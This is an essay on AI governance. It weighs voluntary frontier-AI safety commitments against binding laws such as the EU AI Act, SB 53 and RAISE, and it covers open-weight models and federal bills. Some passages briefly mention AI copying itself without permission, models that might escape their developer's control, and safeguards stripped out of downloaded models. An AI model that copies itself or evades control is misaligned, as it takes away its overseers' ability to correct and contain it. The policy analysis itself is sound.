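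Another appeal that autumn also lacked the two most important countries, the United States and China. On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and common standards, and asked UN members to consider a new institution to verify them. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Emirati signature covers the Gulf's best-known developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but the other signatories govern few companies that could build a frontier model.

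### The Dumfries House Principles

Google, which was missing in Paris, was involved in the British principles of 4 December, but it remains disputed whether any company signed them. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the British news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping draft the principles and attending the reception.

Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and there should be international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. These are sensible subjects for red lines, but calling for an agreement doesn't commit a developer to observe them, so an OpenAI or Google executive can support the principle today without changing any threshold.

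The organisers aimed to frame human values and limits, not to prescribe a system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The Royal Academy of Engineering's president, John Lazar, said engineers must now put the principles into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Until they do, outsiders have nothing specific to check, so the principles add little to common content.

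Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a global agreement. The G20 offers wider reach than Paris did, because the United States and China are both members.

### Why one uncovered developer matters

A developer that has signed none of the commitments can harm people beyond its own customers, particularly if it releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, at a small fraction of what it cost to build, and the developer can't recall the copies. The Paris signatories' means of shutdown would work on a model running on the developer's own computers, but not on downloaded copies. Signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs have the same problem because they also publish weights.

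In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model might therefore appear in an open-weight model with a similar lag. The lag could be longer or shorter for any particular ability, because the estimate is for general capability.

A developer that the commitments don't cover can also reduce what OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are committed to doing, because all three make some of their promises depend on other companies' models or safeguards. They could then do less without breaking those promises. For example, a single careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from one of its two promises to delay.

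Customers have reasons other than avoiding safeguards to choose downloadable models. One is that nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the customer's own machines. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security. A foreign hospital or bank that had built its software on the model would have seen how quickly access can end.

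Under the Seoul commitments, a company can still publish a model's weights if its assessment shows that the risk stays below its thresholds. But the assessment has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so the developer should test a version that doesn't refuse requests and let outsiders try to retrain it. If that version crosses a threshold, the company would have to withhold the weights. A Chinese developer could do the same under the open-source line in its own commitments, although that line specifies only "appropriate" measures.

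### Would covering the leaders be enough for a time?

Supporters of a narrower agreement can reply that dangerous abilities appear first in the most advanced models, which only a few companies build. The computing power behind those models is also concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. A commitment that covered every leading American developer would therefore cover most of the machines able to train a frontier model. However, the location of these machines only roughly indicates who uses them, because companies can rent computers abroad.

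Commitments that cover the leading developers also give everyone else early warning of new risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, with some runs costing under $50. If the first developer to reach such an ability reports the flaws privately, software makers can fix many of them before an open-weight model can find them.

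To illustrate how much harm this head start could prevent, suppose that a new ability would cause 10 units of harm a month without safeguards and 1 unit with them, and that attackers always use the least protected model available. The table shows the harm over the first year if an unprotected open-weight model is released after four months.

| Who takes precautions | Harm over twelve months | Reduction |
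|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | None |
| The leaders only | 84 | 30% |
| The leaders only, and others use the four months to halve the later harm | 44 | 63% |
| Everybody | 12 | 90% |

If the commitments cover only the leading developers, most of the benefit in this example comes from what other people do with the warning. Four months may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is a short time to prepare for a new pathogen, since even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and authorise. The head start could also shrink. If the open-weight model arrived after one month and nobody had prepared, covering the leaders would reduce the harm by less than 8%.

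The reply is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. Someone who wants to build a weapon can wait for a less advanced model, so protection against misuse is only as strong as the least careful developer's safeguards. A model that might escape its developer's control is most worrying when it is more capable than anything defenders have, and the leading developers will usually build that model first. A commitment among five or six companies could therefore be valuable against loss of control even if DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't join, as long as staying out didn't help them take the lead.

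## Do voluntary commitments lead to binding rules or delay them?

A law can bind developers that refuse to sign voluntary commitments, so the commitments may matter most for their effect on legislation. Supporters see them as a trial stage in which companies work out practices that legislators can later require. Critics suspect that the commitments make legislation look unnecessary.

### From company policy to statute

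*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, February 2025) describes an optimistic scenario in which voluntary commitments lead to binding rules. In this scenario, one company writes a policy, governments turn the idea into a joint pledge, and the practices that prove workable become normal in the industry. Legislators can then require those practices if too few companies follow them or if the norm is too weak. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, because airlines adopted technical standards through their associations before the Federal Aviation Administration made them rules.

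Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and have become a legal requirement. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and the Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to write their own. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, requires signatories to have one. California made frameworks a legal duty two months later with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

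| | EU AI Act and its code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers as in California |
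| What they must publish | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk; the Commission gets the full versions | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
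| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's law with the other two as transparency legislation, meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

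The state laws changed the legal status of developers' frameworks more than their content. Under California's SB 53, a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, and it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days. But each company still chooses its thresholds, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to stop training. The law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, so it could continue to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

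An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required for models with High cyber abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. A duty to follow one's own framework therefore has the same weakness as a deception claim, because both are easiest to enforce against the companies that write the most precise commitments.

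Stricter proposals failed in both states. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated amendments that removed the ban, lowered the fines and brought the bill close to California's law.

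This history supports the hopeful account. Legislators could require companies to publish frameworks partly because the leading ones already did and could hardly call it impossible. But this existing practice may also have limited what the laws required. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, given that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

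### An optional code behind a compulsory law

The EU's voluntary code explains how developers can meet binding obligations under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it gives little detail on how to do this.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to find another adequate way to show this, and the Commission has warned such developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes account of commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Under the Act, however, only a formal European standard gives a developer the legal presumption that it has complied, and only for the requirements the standard covers, so following the code isn't an automatic defence.

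Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if the remaining risk is below it. The code keeps this commitment from the Seoul text, but the American states left it out. As at Seoul, the company makes the judgement first, but it has to send its reasoning to a regulator that can demand more information, order changes and impose fines.

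Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act still applies to both companies, so Meta kept its duties but gave up a convenient way to prove compliance. Signing doesn't prevent an investigation. In late 2026 the Commission was reportedly considering cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed.

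### How a promise can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the theory behind the critics' suspicion in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. If the companies have already done enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the money and effort of campaigning for it.

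Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 points to the public, and campaigning for it would take time and money worth 4. With no self-regulation, people campaign and end up with 6. If companies offer precautions worth 7, a law would add only 3 points, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 7 instead of 6, and the companies avoid both the stricter law and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation can block a law and leave everyone better off.

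The result depends on the companies doing what they promised. If they announce precautions worth 7 but deliver 2, and nobody can tell, the public still doesn't campaign and ends up worse off than with the law. Poor auditing therefore makes a voluntary commitment a more dangerous substitute for legislation. Companies must also offer more when campaigning becomes easier. If a frightening accident cut the cost of campaigning from 4 to 1, they would have to offer precautions worth more than 9.

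Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this on American data. Toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if companies there had more reason to fear new rules. AI commitments have followed a similar pattern. The White House text came in the first summer after ChatGPT made AI a political issue, and the Joint Commitment came after the break-ins of 2026. But this pattern doesn't show whether promises delay laws or lead to them, because fear of legislation could produce a promise in either case.

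There is more direct evidence that a developer tried to substitute a voluntary agreement for binding rules. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a developer could have met the state's legal requirements by making a promise to a federal agency. California didn't adopt the proposal in that form. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund a political group that later campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored RAISE.

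### Testing the theory on the US Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 looks like the case the theory describes. Its text, as quoted by The Western Journal, acknowledges that turning its controls into law "may make sense" as AI develops, but sets no date or criteria for doing so. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* notes that President Trump, who signed the commitment, has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

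However, the accord can't have caused the deadlock in Congress, which came first. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the window for acting before the November elections was "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of 29 September, before the signing became news, that negotiations between the parties had stalled. By 1 October a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

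The accord also failed to satisfy the people who wanted a law. At a Senate hearing the next day, Richard Blumenthal said that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", and Andy Kim called for faster action (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). In the model's terms, the companies had offered too little when campaigning took little effort.

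The elections then strengthened the case for a law. Democrats won both houses, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan began to strengthen the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

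The accord could still delay legislation, because it gives the president a reason to call a bill unnecessary. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making risk frameworks compulsory, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

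The longer record is also hard to attribute to the commitments. Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI more than three years after the White House promised, in the fact sheet archived by AGORA, to pursue legislation. But a new president had taken office in the meantime and, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, set out to remove rules he thought held back American AI.

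His administration has also opposed binding rules in the states. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This attempt to delay regulation began nine months before the accord and relied on lawsuits and federal funding rather than promises.

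Voluntary arrangements may also lead to mandatory government control without legislation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of when companies release frontier models through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in near-total secrecy and with no explicit authority from Congress. If that is right, developers must already comply without the published standards and rights of appeal that a statute would normally provide.

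### What developers now ask for

By the summer of 2026 the leading developers no longer claimed that their promises were enough. In his June essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the risks would appear. Detailed rules might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers, and disclosure would supply the evidence for better ones. He thought that evidence now existed, particularly in the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to attack computer systems, and he now wanted regulation modelled on aviation, with compulsory outside tests and a government power to block or reverse a release.

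Anthropic (2026) published a framework for such a law alongside the essay, calling transparency alone "not sufficient for advanced AI". Under the proposal, developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, and fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the proposal.

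OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published the same month, lists the White House commitments among the "building blocks" that already exist, which is how commitments should be used under the hopeful account. It proposes that Congress adopt the parts that the state laws have in common, which OpenAI calls reverse federalism. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He endorsed four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also said that any standards the industry agreed on would complement a law, not replace it.

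The proposals differ most on who could stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Outside evaluators | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | None for the federal evaluator; a developer could release if the evaluation ran late | Private assessors, under standards still to be written | Overridden where they address the same frontier risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Several options, including an agency that acts directly or through a court | Standards, possibly licences and random assignment | Overridden only by a rigorous federal law |
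| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | An emergency shutdown power | Standards and licences | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Self-certified; developers may pay them | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports; states couldn't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

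Anthropic's draft bill became public through a leak to Politico on 16 October. It would let the government ask a court to suspend a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, argued on X that the draft would probably make it harder for courts to block a model than it is now.

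Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was less severe, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill". He thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers, but stronger on auditors' access to information. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, since the government had ordered one of its models suspended that June.

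Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted to see in law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The draft is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's framework of four months earlier, in which the company warned against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

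A weak federal law could delay stronger rules more effectively than a voluntary promise can, because it can forbid states to legislate. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found this danger in OpenAI's blueprint. If Congress overrode state laws at once but the federal tests took years to develop, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones worked. Trahan's revision of 19 November would avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard. More protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

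Trade groups object that a floor would leave companies with many different sets of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in December that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a proposal to block state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

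### Do such rules protect the companies that ask for them?

When a market leader asks for regulation, its smaller rivals may suspect that it wants to keep them out of the market. Fortune (2026) reported this "regulatory moat" objection in August, after OpenAI asked California to add duties to SB 53. Senator Josh Hawley similarly opposes letting developers write the rules or exempting them from competition law, and he wants them to pay for the harm they cause.

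The usual reply is that the rules cover only very large companies. Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no duties under it. Lehane likewise wants the duties limited to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

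This answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for one that is about to become a frontier developer. Khan calls the cost of audits and tests at that point a "tollbooth". If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its recent rate of sales. A young developer might afford 1%, but a long wait for government approval could hurt it more, because it has fewer older products to sell in the meantime.

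Where legislators set the threshold also matters. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that Anthropic's draft set it low enough to affect much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Legislators could raise the threshold, phase in the duties or pay for a new entrant's first evaluation without exempting the leading developers, whose models are the main reason for the law.

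### Can one jurisdiction's law spread?

A law passed in Brussels or Sacramento might change what developers do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" and set out five conditions for it, some of which frontier AI meets better than others.

| Bradford's condition | How far frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Well. The EU has about 450 million people and many business customers |
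| The capacity to regulate | Partly. The Commission can demand information and impose fines, but the AI Office is new and has to judge very technical evidence |
| A preference for strict rules | Mostly, though the US government has pressed the EU to relax its digital rules |
| Targets that can't move away | Partly. European customers stay in Europe, but a developer can withhold a model from them |
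| A product that is costly to adapt for each market | Well for training and testing, badly for release dates and product features |

The last condition explains why some duties spread more easily than others. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so if it finds a dangerous ability while testing for the European regulator, it knows that the model it sells elsewhere has that ability too. If it then makes the model itself safer, customers outside Europe also benefit. People outside Europe can also read a published framework. But other governments learn nothing from a confidential report to the AI Office, and a developer can switch on a filter for European users alone.

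Developers can withhold a model from a market whose rules they object to. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its upcoming multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about privacy, but a developer could also withhold a model over a safety test.

Leaving Europe permanently would usually cost far more than complying. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion a year worldwide and a fifth of that in the EU. It would lose $10 billion in annual sales by leaving, while the largest fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion. Holding back one model from the EU for a month would cost at most about $830 million in sales, and probably much less, because most customers would keep using the previous model. The developer is therefore more likely to release first in America and later in Europe.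 Europeans would get a tested model, but the test wouldn't slow the race between developers, and other countries would bear the early risk.

Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, which gives the state one advantage over Brussels. These companies could withhold a model from Europe much more easily than move their research staff out of California.

Laws can also spread when other legislatures copy them, as New York did with California's. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a move "toward a common baseline". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risk, although the maximum fine is only about $20,000.

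Neither route reaches a developer that doesn't need access to the market. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for free may earn little in Europe, so the threat of exclusion has less force. The AI Act applies to open-weight models with systemic risk, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European staff or assets, and Europeans could still download the model from servers abroad.
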